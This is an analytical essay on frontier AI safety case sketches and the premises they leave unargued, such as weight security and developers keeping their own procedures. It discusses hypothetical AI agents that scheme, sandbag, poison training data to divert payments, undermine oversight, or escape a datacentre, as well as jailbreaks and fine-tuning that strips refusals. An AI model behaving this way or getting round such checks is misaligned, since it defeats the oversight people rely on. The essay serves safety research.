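# Premises that frontier AI safety case sketches leave out

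## Safety case sketches and the premises they rest on

A safety case is an organised argument that draws on evidence to show that a system is safe enough to use in a stated setting. Operators in nuclear power, aviation and offshore oil have written them for decades, often for a regulator who decides whether the system may run. Since 2024, government institutes, AI companies, nonprofits and academics have tried to apply the method to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Much of their published work consists of sketches, which outline a safety case for a hypothetical or simplified system before much of the evidence has been gathered.

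The sketches focus on what a model can do and what its safeguards prevent. Their conclusions also depend on other premises, for example that nobody steals the model and that the company follows the procedures it has described. If one of these premises is false, the conclusion no longer follows, whether or not anyone argued for the premise.

### Origins

Britain's Nuclear Installations Act of 1965 required every nuclear plant to have a licence before operating, and a standard licence condition is that the operator produce and maintain an adequate safety case (Wilkinson, *Safety Cases*, 2002). Similar requirements for the chemical industry followed accidents. In 1974, an explosion at Flixborough killed 28 people on the site after a badly executed modification to the process. The Seveso disaster in Italy two years later led to a European directive and, in 1984, to British regulations that required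 manufacturers to write safety reports on their own sites.

The offshore oil industry was late to adopt safety cases. After the fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, Lord Cullen's inquiry made 106 recommendations. The first, quoted in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation. Regulations put this into law in 1992, according to *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), a review by HSE, the British safety regulator.

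In these regimes, the operator writes the safety case because the operator creates the risk and knows the plant. An independent regulator then challenges the case. Wilkinson, who worked on offshore safety for the Australian government, argues that a case must cover both the technical and managerial sides of an installation, and is flawed if it emphasizes one at the expense of the other, because analyses of disasters almost always reveal both kinds of failure. He adds that inspectors have found poor installations whose safety cases described conditions as better than they were.

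In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) acknowledge the criticism that safety cases give a false sense of assurance. They also concede that there is little empirical evidence of safety cases' effect, though most practitioners think they work.

### Claims, evidence and side-claims

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives define what "safe enough" means, for example a maximum yearly probability of a given harm. The arguments break an objective down into smaller claims, and the evidence supports those claims. The scope sets the conditions under which the safety case holds.

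*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) works through a small example from software testing. Engineers who want to establish that their test process is sound make three subclaims: the test oracle (whatever decides if a test has passed) is sound, the test procedure is sound, and the software under test is the software that will actually run. Each subclaim needs evidence. For the oracle, the engineers might cite its good performance on the previous version of the system. A critic will ask whether the requirements have changed since then. If they have, even slightly, the old results have no bearing on the new requirements, and Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that this evidence is worth nothing without further information.

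Even if the engineers repair that gap and have good evidence for all three subclaims, the conclusion does not follow, because testing might go wrong in some fourth way. They also need a side-claim, an additional statement that makes the step from subclaims to claim deductive, meaning that the claim must be true if the subclaims and side-claim are true. Otherwise, the subclaims only make the claim more likely. Here, the side-claim is that the three conditions cover every threat to the soundness of the process, and it needs its own evidence, much like a hazard analysis. Bloomfield and Rushby want as many steps as possible to be deductive, because every doubt then concerns a specific statement that a reviewer can challenge. When the writers of a safety case cannot yet say what is missing, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding an unsupported side-claim that reads "something missing here" as a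 reminder.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a published safety case sketch about cyberattacks. The sketch's top claim, that deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk, rests on two subclaims. The first is that the system would not make attackers more effective at conventional attacks in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. The second is that it poses no risk of novel attacks. A reviewer can ask whether "conventional" and "novel" attacks together cover every kind of cyber risk, and whether the system the developer evaluated is the one people will be running a year later.

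Safety cases for older technologies could usually assume that the system would stay as it was when assessed. An aircraft control system, for example, does not change until the next design change or certification. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why AI is different. Developers discover a model's capabilities after training, whereas aircraft engineers specify behaviour beforehand. Prompts, further training and added software all alter the risk. And many organisations build on a proprietary model that its supplier can update without notice, so they cannot freeze the configuration they have assured.

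### Sketches and full cases

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), then the AI Safety Institute, began a programme of safety case sketches in 2024. AISI reasoned that tests showing a model lacked dangerous capabilities were enough to rule out the severe risks it had in mind, such as irreversible loss of human control, for the models of that time. It said these tests would not be enough for much more capable models, and that the methods that might replace them were still open research problems. A full safety case for such models would have to assume the results of future experiments, so AISI wrote sketches instead.

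A safety case sketch describes one safety method in detail, openly relies on guesses where necessary, and lists the evidence that a real case would need. AISI argued that detailed sketches are easier to check for holes than high-level arguments, help researchers decide what to work on, and teach lessons that would carry over even if the methods changed. It also expected full cases to combine several kinds of evidence, including evidence about the deployment context and about organisation within the AI company. A sketch of one technical method can leave those out and still be useful, but it is a mistake to read its conclusion as a verdict on a deployment.

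Buhl and colleagues include a miniature safety case sketch for a trillion-parameter model that anyone with a free online account can use. An AI assistant flags suspected violations of the usage policy to staff. The objective is to keep the probability of an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The sketch uses an inability argument, which holds that the system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm, even without safeguards. Its assumptions allow for a year of expected improvement in prompting and scaffolding (software that extends what a model can do), plus a set amount of additional training. Past that point, the developer must prepare a new safety case. Buhl and colleagues state that they do not claim a case with this structure or substance would be sufficient or sound.

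Buhl and colleagues say that the scope of a safety case should cover more than the miniature sketch does. A developer should specify the system and its intended deployment, including whether the model weights will be public. (The weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone with a copy can run and alter it outside the developer's safeguards.) The developer should also state which later changes the case covers, which require a new case, how long the case is valid, what it assumes, and which uses it excludes. Buhl and colleagues give the example of a case that assumes a safeguard can resist jailbreaking (prompts that get around it), and they give medical diagnosis as an example of an excluded use. Reviewers should judge whether the assumptions are reasonable.

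People use general-purpose models for almost anything, so the scope of a frontier AI safety case tends to be broad, and nobody can examine every possible scenario. Narrowing the scope makes the argument easier but leaves more of the model's actual use uncovered.

### The six steps of Clymer and colleagues

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, March 2024) set out a six-step procedure for building a complete safety case, at a time when hardly anyone had published on the subject in detail. The case must show that the probability of the AI systems causing a catastrophe during a fixed deployment window is below some threshold, for example 0.1%.

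1. Define the macrosystem and the deployment decision. The macrosystem is everything the developer wants to deploy: the AI models, other software, the people who review flagged outputs, and governance procedures. A decision might be to give 1,000 beta users access through a chat console.
2. Specify unacceptable outcomes. The developer turns "will not cause a catastrophe" into concrete statements, such as that the AI systems will not copy their own weights off the company's servers.
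3. Justify deployment assumptions. The developer supports the claims about the setting on which the rest of the argument relies.
4. Decompose the macrosystem into subsystems small enough to analyse, for instance one model together with a classifier that monitors its outputs.
5. Assess the risk from each subsystem acting alone.
6. Assess the risk from subsystems interacting, which includes coordinated misbehaviour and jailbreaks that spread from one AI system to another.

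Most of the technical substance is in step 5, where developers can argue that a system is unable to cause the harm, that control measures prevent the harm, that the system behaves as intended despite being capable of harm, or that credible AI advisers vouch for it. Clymer and colleagues also warn against using simple arithmetic here. If each of *n* subsystems had an independent probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, the overall risk would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. But developers who catch a failed attempt will react by tightening controls or withdrawing the systems, which changes the odds of the next one.

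Step 3 concerns claims that do not depend on how the AI systems behave. Clymer and colleagues give two examples in their summary: that the weights are secure from human actors, and that companies with fine-tuning access will follow the terms of service. Fine-tuning is additional training on chosen data, so a customer with access can change a model's behaviour after the developer has finished testing it. Both claims support the assumption that the system in use is still the one that was tested. A thief can strip the safeguards from a stolen copy, and a dishonest customer might do something similar with authorised access.

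The fuller discussion of step 3 is three sentences long, while steps 5 and 6 get several pages each. It proposes that outside auditors try to break the developer's security, to support the claim that outsiders will not steal the weights. It proposes nothing comparable for the customers and their terms of service. Still, the premises had their own step from the start, with an instruction to justify them, so they had already been identified when some later sketches left them unargued.

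Clymer and colleagues show that inability arguments can still depend on the security of the model's weights. A model too weak to do harm is harmless even if stolen, but it can become more dangerous during the deployment window, through modification or because someone invents better scaffolding. The developer can either demonstrate a wide margin of safety beforehand or watch for such advances and withdraw the model in time. Withdrawal works only if no copies are outside the developer's control, so the monitoring option assumes that the weights are secure.

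### How a premise goes unargued

Writers discharge a premise by supporting it with an argument and evidence, in the same safety case or in another that it cites. They can leave a premise undischarged in four ways, and a reviewer has to handle each differently.

Some safety case papers explicitly exclude certain risks. Clymer and colleagues restrict the term "safety case" to catastrophes, on the scale of billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, and note that in other contexts it could apply to harmful bias and other risks outside that definition. Buhl and colleagues say in a footnote that safety cases may also need arguments about the diffuse effects of widespread use, but they limit themselves to capabilities because developers' existing safety frameworks do. Such exclusions narrow the conclusion, so a case may be sound about catastrophes but have no bearing on other risks.

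Excluding a *use* is harder. If a developer declares medical diagnosis out of scope and patients consult the model anyway, the declaration doesn't protect them. Buhl and colleagues note that the safety case may have to address how the developer will prevent out-of-scope use. Until it does, the exclusion rests on the unstated premise that people will respect it.

Some safety case sketches assume a premise in one line. In their standard structure for a control argument, Clymer and colleagues list "AI system weights are secured" under prerequisite claims, separate from the claim that their control arguments support. The conclusion is just as broad, but it now depends on the weights being secured. Readers can ask for evidence that this condition holds, but they will miss it if they read only the top claim.

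Writers who present a case as a diagram can also show the premise in the diagram. The usual convention comes from the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), published by SCSC, a British club of safety engineers. A context box states the conditions that limit a claim. An oval with the letter A marks an assumption, defined as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement". A hollow diamond under a claim marks an argument that the writers have deliberately not developed. In the standard's own example, the strategy is to argue that every hazard has been eliminated, and the whole argument depends on the assumption, shown in an oval, that all credible hazards have been identified.

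The diamond shows that a claim in the argument still needs support. A context box looks more like background information, and an out-of-scope label inside one can move a real condition for safety to the margin of the diagram. Context and assumptions also apply to the whole argument beneath them without being restated, so a specialist who reviews only a lower branch may never see them.

Finally, writers may never mention the premise. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer whose criticism Clymer and colleagues discuss, observed that safety arguments often omit important considerations or threats and that evaluators may not notice. Charles Haddon-Cave reached a similar view after examining the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft, and proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases" that direct attention to possible failures. Clymer and colleagues propose that regulators read both, with independent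 experts writing the risk case. That seems the right remedy for omitted premises, because nothing in the text of the safety case would prompt a reviewer to question them.

### A bound on the risk

How much does an unargued premise matter? Ord and two colleagues at Oxford worked on a closely related problem, the safety of particle colliders. A report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion really gives the probability on the condition that its argument is sound, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg point out in *Probing the Improbable* (2008). Writing X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound", the full probability is

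P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A).

In their example, the reader assumes a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The total risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

For a safety case whose premises are known, one can divide "the argument is unsound" into the separate ways in which a premise might fail. Let r be the risk that the case shows when all its premises hold. Then

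P(harm) ≤ r + Σ P(premise *i* fails) × P(harm | premise *i* fails),

where the sum runs over all the premises.

Harm occurs either while every premise holds or while at least one has failed. The probability that every premise holds and harm occurs is at most r. For any single premise, the probability that it fails and harm occurs is the product of the two factors in the sum. The sum of these products covers every situation in which some premise has failed, and it counts each situation once for every premise that failed, so it can overstate the risk but cannot understate it. The bound therefore holds however the premises are related, which matters because a company that neglects its procedures may well neglect its security too.

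Dependence between failures affects the probability estimates used in a safety case. The probability of harm given stolen weights has to be an average over the circumstances in which thefts actually occur, including those where other protections have also failed. An estimate that assumes the other protections are working will usually be too low.

Multiplying confidences is more familiar but lacks this robustness. Bloomfield and Rushby allow it only where the steps are deductive and the subclaims independent. For dependent subclaims, they call for a technique that models the dependence, such as a Bayesian belief net. For steps that are not deductive, they propose adding up the doubts in the subclaims, which they describe as sound but often highly conservative. Barrett and colleagues tried both multiplying confidences and adding doubts on a seven-component fragment of the cyber sketch. Either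 way, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each component to reach 95% in the claim the components supported. The bound above also adds doubts, but it weights each by the chance that harm follows. If harm were certain whenever a premise failed, every weight would be 1 and the bound would equal the sum of doubts plus r.

Take a case with one unargued premise and some invented figures. The developer shows a risk of r = 0.1% on the assumption that the weights stay secure. Suppose there is a 5% chance during the deployment window that they do not, and a 4% chance of the harm if they do not. The product is 0.2%, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.3%, three times what the developer showed. (If 0.1% is the exact risk with the weights secure, the exact total is 0.295%, so the bound gives away very little here.)

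More testing of the model would hardly help in this example, because even with r at zero the bound would be 0.2%, twice the threshold that Clymer and colleagues use for illustration. The miniature sketch by Buhl and colleagues uses a stricter objective of one in ten million per year. Meeting it with the same invented 4% would require the chance of losing the weights to be no more than 2.5 in a million per year, even if the model contributed no risk of its own.

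The bound has no term for unstated premises or for kinds of harm that the scope excludes. Excluded harms need a separate estimate. The best available figure for unstated premises may be a general rate of error in expert work. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if all journals faced the scrutiny that leading ones do. They treat such a rate as a minimum for serious flaws, since many mistakes never lead to a retraction.

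## What the published sketches argue for, assume and exclude

Six safety case sketches from 2024 and 2025 have enough detail for a reader to check them premise by premise. Four of the premises are that the model weights stay secure, that the developer follows its own procedures, that misuse and later changes to the model stay within limits, and that interacting AI systems stay safe together. The fifth is that a safety case can leave out harms that build up slowly across society. (Another group of sketches deals with control protocols, meaning the monitoring and review that a developer puts around a model it does not trust. Those arguments hold only while the developer keeps the measures in force.)

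### Authors, systems and top claims

In *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (Anthropic, 2024), Roger Grosse writes as a hypothetical developer with a model at AI Safety Level 4. Anthropic had not yet defined this tier of its safety policy, but expected it to cover abilities such as replicating in the real world or doing AI research autonomously. The developer cannot rule out that the model would deliberately underperform in tests or undermine monitoring, so it has to show that the model will not succeed at three kinds of sabotage: harming the organisation that uses it, hiding its behaviour until deployment, and undermining oversight.

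One sketch relies on features, which are patterns inside the network that seem to correspond to recognisable concepts. The developer looks for features associated with deception or harmful plans, and ends any session in which the most worrying ones become active. In another sketch, which covers only the undermining of oversight, the developer tests whether one stage of training rewards deception. Grosse sets no numerical threshold for acceptable risk, describes the sketches as "not full-fledged safety cases", and thinks none fully succeeds against sabotage.

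Scheming means that an AI system covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) is by Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, most of whom were at Apollo Research, an AI evaluation group. They imagine an agent that an AI company uses internally to produce training data for its business partners' models. The agent can do work that would take a research engineer six to eight hours, and it can read the company's code and chat channels. They examine the danger that it poisons the training data, for example so that a model for processing invoices later diverts payments to a wallet the agent controls.

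The top claim is that deploying the agent poses no unacceptable risk during its one-year lifetime. To support this, Balesni and colleagues would have to show that every threat is acceptable. They do so only for data poisoning and leave the rest of the list as an ellipsis.

Their example also shows how a safety case comes to depend on more premises as models improve. The developer first tries to argue that the agent cannot scheme, but the agent performs well on tests of scheming reasoning. The developer then tries to argue that the agent cannot cause the harm, but it succeeds about half the time when told to carry out the attack in a simulation. The developer then has to rely on safeguards, which apply only to the copies that the developer runs.

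*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), written jointly by the nonprofit Centre for the Governance of AI and AISI, still uses the inability argument. It is the cyber sketch that Barrett, Fox and colleagues later examined, and it gives developers a template for arguing that a frontier model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. A developer first describes a route to harm, such as the model helping someone without security expertise to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The developer then chooses exercises that stand in for the real task and shows that the model cannot raise that person's performance to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.

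The template has two levels above the cyber claim. The top level contains the objective for the whole system, and the one below it is headed "Overall risk decomposition (out-of-scope)". There, a full case would have to establish that the developer has identified all the major kinds of risk, and that risks that are acceptable individually are still acceptable together. Goemans and colleagues don't attempt this argument, and they expect developers to rely on third parties, including governments, for it, but the template shows where it belongs.

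AISI staff wrote most of *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025). In debate training, two AI systems argue over an answer, a judge picks the winner, and the developer rewards each system accordingly, in the hope that honesty becomes the best strategy. The sketch concerns a slightly superhuman research agent inside an AI company. Company staff send it questions in an offline datacentre, let it work for perhaps 12 hours, receive something like a research paper, and reset the datacentre. A second copy, the oracle, talks with staff but cannot run code.

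Buhl and colleagues claim that the agent will not cause unacceptable outcomes, because debate training keeps its error rate low and a few errors can do only limited damage in this setting. They identify three threats (false research, malicious code hidden in the output, and escape from the datacentre) but make the argument only for the first. The oracle needs a separate argument, which would have to cover persuasion, blackmail, misleading advice and staff losing skill through overreliance.

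*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues at Redwood Research, AISI and elsewhere, 2025) makes the top-level claim that an AI assistant, which would be dangerous without safeguards, does not increase one class of risk above a set threshold. The safeguards include training the assistant to refuse harmful requests, identity checks, classifiers and account bans. The adversary is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks on an attempt. A red team is paid to get around the safeguards and measures how long this takes, and the developer uses the result to estimate the risk.

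### An outside review of Google DeepMind's case

The sixth sketch concerns a real model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a safety case published in 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that it lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming. They reason that, to do so, a misaligned AI would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, meaning an understanding of its own circumstances. They then use tests on proxy tasks to show that the model lacks at least one of these, so the conclusion follows if both steps are right.

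*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of this argument by six people, who each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months. Google DeepMind clarified what it meant by the top claim before the project began and could comment on a draft, but had little other involvement. The reviewers first read the case independently, then checked each step of the logic, built their own model of the system, looked for routes to harm and wrote counter-arguments.

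They found it unclear whether the case had played any part in the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 or was only exploratory research. The top claim was very broad but seemed intended to cover only misalignment. A reader could not tell whether it also covered harm from mistakes, or from a person misusing a model that was also scheming. Google DeepMind had described mistakes and "multi-agent structural risks" as categories of risk in other work, but its safety framework covered neither.

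The case also left the system and the setting unclear. The "AI model" might have been the language model alone, or the model together with its tools, memory, scaffolding and guardrails. The case applied to "internal deployment" but didn't specify which teams would use the model, for what purposes or under what oversight. Google has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Chrome. A model that a few researchers use for experiments carries very different risks from one that writes code across the whole company.

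Google DeepMind's case also did not define "severe harm". The company had written elsewhere that society should decide which harms are severe. Barrett and colleagues reply that, until society agrees, the developer has to say what scale of harm its case covers. So that they could continue, they defined severe harm themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They also wanted the developer to justify how long the case would remain valid and to state what observed behaviour would invalidate it. The case relied on the model lacking certain abilities, including situational awareness. Developers try to increase this awareness because it makes for a better product, so Google DeepMind was itself working to increase it.

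The review also identified a premise about the company itself. Google DeepMind concluded that a scheming AI would need exceptional stealth, relying on the claim that "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". Barrett and colleagues found a short analogy with employees in support of this claim, but no worked examples or formal threat modelling. They offer two counter-examples. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, with estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the UK alone. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million.

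CrowdStrike is the stronger example, because Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. Both incidents show that one change can pass ordinary checks and cause great damage without stealth, though, because they were accidents, they do not show that someone could repeatedly sabotage a company unnoticed. The safety case therefore depends on how well Google's oversight works, which tests of the model cannot establish.

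The reviewers could assess only what Google DeepMind had published, and the company may have had an internal system model or hazard analysis. Barrett and colleagues also praise the case for being unusually explicit about its structure and possible weaknesses, which allowed them to find so much to question.

### How the six sketches treat the premises

In the table, "argued" means that the writers make a claim and say what evidence would support it. "Assumed" means that the argument relies on the premise without supporting it. "Excluded" means that the writers set the subject aside, and "absent" means that they do not address it. The entries for Google DeepMind are based on the review.

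| Sketch | Weights stay secure | Developer follows its procedures | Misuse and later changes stay within limits | Interacting systems stay safe | Slow harms to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (sabotage) | Assumed: safeguards would lapse "if the model were stolen" | Assumed: after repeated alarms, "we discontinue the model" | Misuse assumed: a filter will "spot anything overtly bad". Changes absent | Absent: the claims concern sabotage by one model | Absent: the aim is to rule out catastrophes |
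| Balesni and colleagues (scheming) | Assumed: "model weights are secure from theft and tampering" | Assumed: a deployment caught misbehaving "will be immediately shut down" | Misuse excluded: "we exclude catastrophic risks from AI system misuse". Changes assumed: the system "will not be modified" | Assumed: tests predict behaviour among "millions of people and other AI systems" | Excluded: risks "unlikely to pose catastrophic threats" |
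| Goemans and colleagues (cyberattacks) | Absent: they discuss only deliberate "open source" release | Argued: evidence that "the developer will respond to novel risks effectively" | Misuse argued: the system "cannot uplift cyberattackers". Changes argued: "the safety case will be revised" | Absent: the side-claim adds up "individual risks", not systems | Excluded: "Overall risk decomposition (out-of-scope)" |
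| Buhl and colleagues (debate) | Assumed: "sufficient security in the environment implementation" | Assumed: evidence that the protocol "will in fact be adhered to" is still to come | Misuse assumed: the developer logs questions "to prevent misuse". Changes argued: "online training throughout deployment" | Assumed: "combining the agent and oracle does not increase risk" | Absent: the threats are false research, malicious code and escape |
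| Clymer and colleagues (misuse) | Assumed: outsiders are unlikely to be "motivated and capable of removing safeguards" | Assumed: "If safeguards are kept in place and procedural policies are followed" | Misuse argued: red-team results for one pathway. Changes argued: testing continues "while the model is deployed" | Absent: the claims concern one assistant | Absent: the threshold counts "large-scale harm" |
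| Google DeepMind (scheming), as Barrett and colleagues describe it | Assumed: the claim applies to "internal deployment" | Assumed: "default oversight mechanisms" prevent severe harm | Misuse absent: "unclear" whether in scope. Changes absent: no statement of what would invalidate the case | Absent: the company's framework omits "multi-agent structural risks" | Excluded: the claim covers only "severe harm" |

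No sketch makes a real argument that the model weights are secure. Balesni and colleagues are the most open about this. They write that a comprehensive case would probably need further kinds of assurance, "from verification of model weight security to developer whistleblower protections", but they cover only evaluations. They do say that security would have to withstand both insiders who misuse their authorised access and the most capable states. Grosse raises theft as a limitation of his control sketch. In Google DeepMind's safety case, the premise that the weights are secure is only implicit, since the claim applies to an internal deployment and a stolen copy would run outside it.

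One piece of evidence Clymer and colleagues list in the misuse sketch is that no outside actor seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. This restates the premise, so the table counts the premise as assumed. The wording leaves out the developer's own staff. It also fits poorly with a threat model limited to novices, because a novice could use weights that someone more capable had stolen and leaked.

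The sketches contain many promises about what the developer will do but give little reason to expect that it will keep them. Clymer and colleagues claim that the developer will correct a dangerous deployment within a month, and they cite its policy of doing so as evidence. A policy shows what a company intends, but further evidence, such as records of drills or an outside audit, is needed to show that staff carry it out.

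The debate sketch shows how a lapse in procedure can invalidate a calculation about the model. Buhl and colleagues compare the number of bad actions the agent is likely to take in one run with the number it would need to sabotage research. In an invented example, the agent takes 1,000 actions per run with an error rate of 0.1%, and sabotage requires ten bad actions. One run then produces one bad action on average. If staff stopped resetting the datacentre between runs, so that errors could build on one another, ten runs would produce the ten needed for sabotage, even though the model's error rate had not changed. Buhl and colleagues note that runs must stay isolated, and suggest regular external checks that the developer follows the protocol.

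Goemans and colleagues come closest to arguing this premise. Their template calls for one protocol for revising the safety case and another for taking the model offline in an emergency. They also note that developers have strong incentives not to shut down a model or withdraw it from the market. They record this as a defeater, meaning a stated reason why a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient, and leave the answer to a comprehensive case. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise the same part of the template for attaching evidence directly to the claim, with no argument for why it is enough. The only entry in this column that counts as argued is therefore weak.

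Misuse gets much fuller treatment as the main subject of the cyber and misuse sketches, though Balesni and colleagues exclude it. Even together, the sketches leave some risks uncovered. Balesni and colleagues point out that a malicious person could fine-tune a model to plant vulnerabilities in code, even if the model could not have devised the plan itself. A test showing that the model cannot scheme would not rule this out. The misuse sketch might not cover it either, since it deals with novices seeking help from an assistant through one pathway.

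Only two of the sketches mention interactions between AI systems. Buhl and colleagues include a side-claim that using the agent and oracle together adds no risk, and say that support for it would have to address covert coordination between the two. They draw this claim in grey to mark it as context outside the main argument. Balesni and colleagues say that tests might miss some abilities because these may appear only when a system is widely used among people and other AI systems.

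None of the published sketches includes an argument about slow harms to society. Balesni and colleagues list an AI system that influences elections and public attitudes towards safety among their threats, so mass persuasion is in scope if the AI is scheming. Their case would not cover similar effects from millions of ordinary conversations with no hidden goal. Clymer and colleagues mention society's resilience as a possible way to offset the danger from models, but they put it out of scope.

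Counting misuse and later changes separately, the table contains 36 judgements: 6 argued, 15 assumed, 4 excluded and 11 absent. In about two-thirds of cases, the sketches at least mention the premise, set it aside or visibly depend on it. The complaint that few authors address these premises is therefore wrong if "address" means mention, but largely right if it means support. Of the six premises that count as argued, five concern misuse or later changes, and the other is the cyber template's evidence about the developer's response.

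Some of these judgements are debatable, but moving a few entries between "assumed" and "absent" would change the totals, not the pattern. It matters more that the six sketches are not independent. AISI staff co-wrote four, and Grosse thanks AISI for guidance throughout the work on a fifth. Similar gaps may partly reflect a shared research programme, so readers cannot infer from the count what developers in general would leave out.

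### Sketches and reports from 2026

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) present a more recent sketch from the position of a customer. The customer is RobotCorp, an imagined maker of robots that work alongside people, which wants a frontier AI agent to write its product code. The sketch is mainly meant to test a method for showing that decision-makers understand the safety case. They consider only harms from scheming, because Google DeepMind's case and a review of it already existed.

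Within that narrow scope, they discuss human insider risk, growth in the agent's abilities during the period of the claim, and faulty code that has already gone out in products, all of which the earlier sketches neglected. The faulty code limits what withdrawal can achieve, because switching off the agent does not repair robots that customers already own. They also conclude that an attack on the assurance process itself could lead to harm.

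RobotCorp would benefit from a safety case for the AI component it is buying, but Barrett and colleagues observe that frontier developers do not currently supply safety cases. Without a documented argument from the supplier to build on, a customer must either investigate the supplier's premises itself or take them on trust.

Engineers from older safety fields have begun to question how the sketches frame the task. Feakins and colleagues argue that the AI literature concentrates on whether a finished model is safe to deploy, whereas a traditional safety case begins with development and continues until the system is retired. They draw a comparison with aviation, where an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not simply because it did not crash in tests. They acknowledge that some AI authors allude to evidence from across the life cycle, but find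 the treatment limited. Their case study combines dangerous weapons capabilities with deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's goals but does not.

Lee and colleagues provide a reusable argument pattern for model updates and redeployment. Their worked example, a government system that evaluates tenders, is closer to everyday practice than the six sketches but less informative about catastrophic risk.

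Anthropic has since moved from sketches to reports on its actual models. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk on the company's pilot sabotage risk report, describes six months of work that drew on information from hundreds of people. The 60-page report identified nine representative pathways to catastrophic harm, and the work revealed constraints that had not come up in hypothetical exercises.

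A later risk report, from 2026, has a separate section on model weight security among the measures meant to block harm, which also include sandboxing and reviews of code changes. Anthropic also assesses monitoring and security in a separate chapter before the risk pathways, which include a model copying itself out of the company and a model poisoning its successors' training data. Separate sections make security part of the argument, so a reviewer can challenge it, but they do not guarantee good evidence.

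## Changes and misuse after deployment

Every test result in a safety case comes from one version of a system and the uses that the testers tried. To apply that result to a deployment, the developer must assume that people will use the same system and stay within the tested range of uses. Either assumption can be false even if nobody breaks a rule. A company might train the model further on company documents, a programmer might connect it to a web browser, or a user might leave it running for a week when the testers stopped after a day.

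An inability argument fails if a change after deployment makes the model capable of the harm. A safeguards argument fails if the change weakens the safeguards or separates them from the model, even if the model is no more capable than before.

| Change after testing | Effect on an inability argument | Effect on a safeguards argument |
|---|---|---|
| Customers fine-tune the model | Training may add abilities that the tests did not find | Training may weaken refusals, even if the data are harmless |
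| Users add tools and scaffolding | The model may complete tasks that it failed without them | Red-team results for a chat assistant may not hold for an agent |
| Users run the model for longer or spend more | A test that stopped early understates what the model can do | Users may find a jailbreak that the red team had no time to find |
| The developer releases the weights | Anyone can make the other changes, and the developer cannot withdraw the model | Monitoring, classifiers and account bans no longer apply, and anyone can train away refusals |

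### Testing the model that people could build

For an inability argument, testers have to look for the most a model could do in other people's hands. In the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues, the most demanding standard of testing includes fine-tuning the model, giving it tools and scaffolding, and repeating this until further effort brings little improvement. Testers should also watch public leaderboards and developer forums for improvements people have made to similar models.

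Goemans and colleagues see two ways this could fall short. Some people will keep their improvements secret, and a state may have better training data than the testers, such as a private collection of software vulnerabilities. In both cases they suggest setting the capability threshold low enough to leave a margin.

They also allow less thorough testing when the attacker is unsophisticated. That is reasonable only if unsophisticated attackers have to make their own improvements. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, computer scientist Stephen Casper says that a search of Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models, turns up some 15,000 that users have modified to try to stop them from refusing harmful requests. A novice can download one of these. Tests of an open model therefore need to match the skill of the most skilled person likely to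 share a modified version, however unskilled the eventual attacker.

A test's time limit can also decide its result. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes an exercise in which AISI told OpenAI models with their safeguards switched off to take control of part of a simulated company network. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, but the median run took 42.6 hours. A 24-hour limit would have turned at least half of those successes into failures, which a developer could have cited as evidence that the model lacked the ability. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra had a median of 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168.

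AISI added that better scaffolding, a bigger budget or a human directing the model could improve the results. Nobody responded to the attack on the simulated network, so the exercise does not show that these models could take over a well-defended company. But a developer making an inability argument has to show that the models could not, which is much harder after a success under easier conditions.

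OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) makes a real inability argument of this kind for two models whose weights the company was releasing. OpenAI warned that attackers could fine-tune the released models to get around refusals or to cause harm directly, and that it could not add safeguards or revoke access after release. Before the release, it therefore trained versions of the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and tested them. An internal safety group concluded that even these versions did not reach the level OpenAI classes as "High". *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the modified versions did worse than OpenAI o3, a closed model that was itself below that level.

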